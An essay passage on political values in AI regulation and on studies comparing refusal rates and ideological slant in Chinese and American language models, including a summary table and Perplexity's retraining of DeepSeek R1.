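Exchanging names can also make a justified value look like a prejudice. When Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, several other powers still allowed theirs. A slave-trading government would have rejected the British rule, and Britain would have rejected a rule that protected the trade. The exchange makes the two positions look equally partisan, even though one of them required people to live as property. The deciding question is whether the slave trader would accept slavery if he were the one enslaved, and the answer doesn't depend on how many countries have abolished the trade.

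Some values in AI rules can be justified outside the jurisdiction that adopted them. An official who lost a pension because of an unexplained social score would have the same reason to object in Beijing, Washington or Brussels, even if only the EU banned social scoring and a government that used it called the ban European ideology. Swapping the names of the countries involved is a good way to identify a rule that the jurisdiction that wrote it would not apply to itself. Testing whether the value behind the rule is justified requires imagining different people in the position of those it affects, then examining their reasons.

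### Whether models from different countries answer differently

If political values in official rules affect how companies train their models, models from different countries should answer political questions differently. They do, although the studies measure the differences better than they explain them.

In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and English, and repeated the experiment 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the GPT and Llama models refused less than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

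The Chinese models were also more restrictive in English. English material is less subject to Chinese censorship, so a lack of training data on these subjects probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Deliberate training or filtering probably explains part of it. But all 145 questions were about China, so the study didn't test whether American models are restrictive about other subjects.

Maarten Buyl and colleagues used a broader sample in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). They asked models from several regions to describe about 4,000 political figures and then rate how favourable each of their own descriptions was, which avoids asking for opinions directly. The same model tended to describe critics of the Chinese government more favourably in English than in Chinese. Western and Chinese models also differed when both answered in English, so language was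 not the only cause. American models also differed from one another, which the companies' nationality can't explain.

Two English-language studies of political bias in AI models support part of the Trump administration's complaint. David Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and found that most scored left of centre. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. No federal rule had required the slant, so a model's politics can come from its training data or its developer's choices without government involvement.

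| Study | Models | Questions | Languages | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 4 Chinese, 5 American | 145 on Chinese politics | Chinese, English | Refusals of 32–36% for two Chinese models, under 3% for GPT and Llama |
| Buyl and colleagues | Several regions | About 4,000 political figures | Chinese, English | More favourable to critics of Beijing in English |
| Rozado | 24 chat models | 11 political tests | English | Most left of centre |
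| Westwood and colleagues | 24 | 30 on American politics | English | Nearly all seen as left-leaning on 18 questions |

The figures in the last column are not comparable. A refusal is easy to count, but "left of centre" depends on which country's centre the test uses, and a moderate position in Sweden may look radical in Texas. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) also found that models often answer the Political Compass, a popular online test, differently when they aren't forced to choose one of its fixed responses, so a forced answer may reveal little about what a model tells ordinary users.

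In February 2025 the American company Perplexity tried something like the separation test on a model itself, retraining DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. It used 40,000 prompts and reported that the new version reasoned about as well as the original. This suggests that developers can remove much of the political refusal without damaging a model's other abilities. Removing an outer filter isn't enough because, as Wong and Fedasiuk point out, a downloaded model still reflects its training data. Perplexity also had to decide what counted as an uncensored answer, so its judgement replaced the Chinese regulator's.

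None of these studies isolates the effect of a particular rule. The American order could make such a study possible. If a company sells one version of a model to federal agencies and another to the public, researchers could ask both versions the same questions about race, sex and American history, and see which answers the company changed to win the contract.
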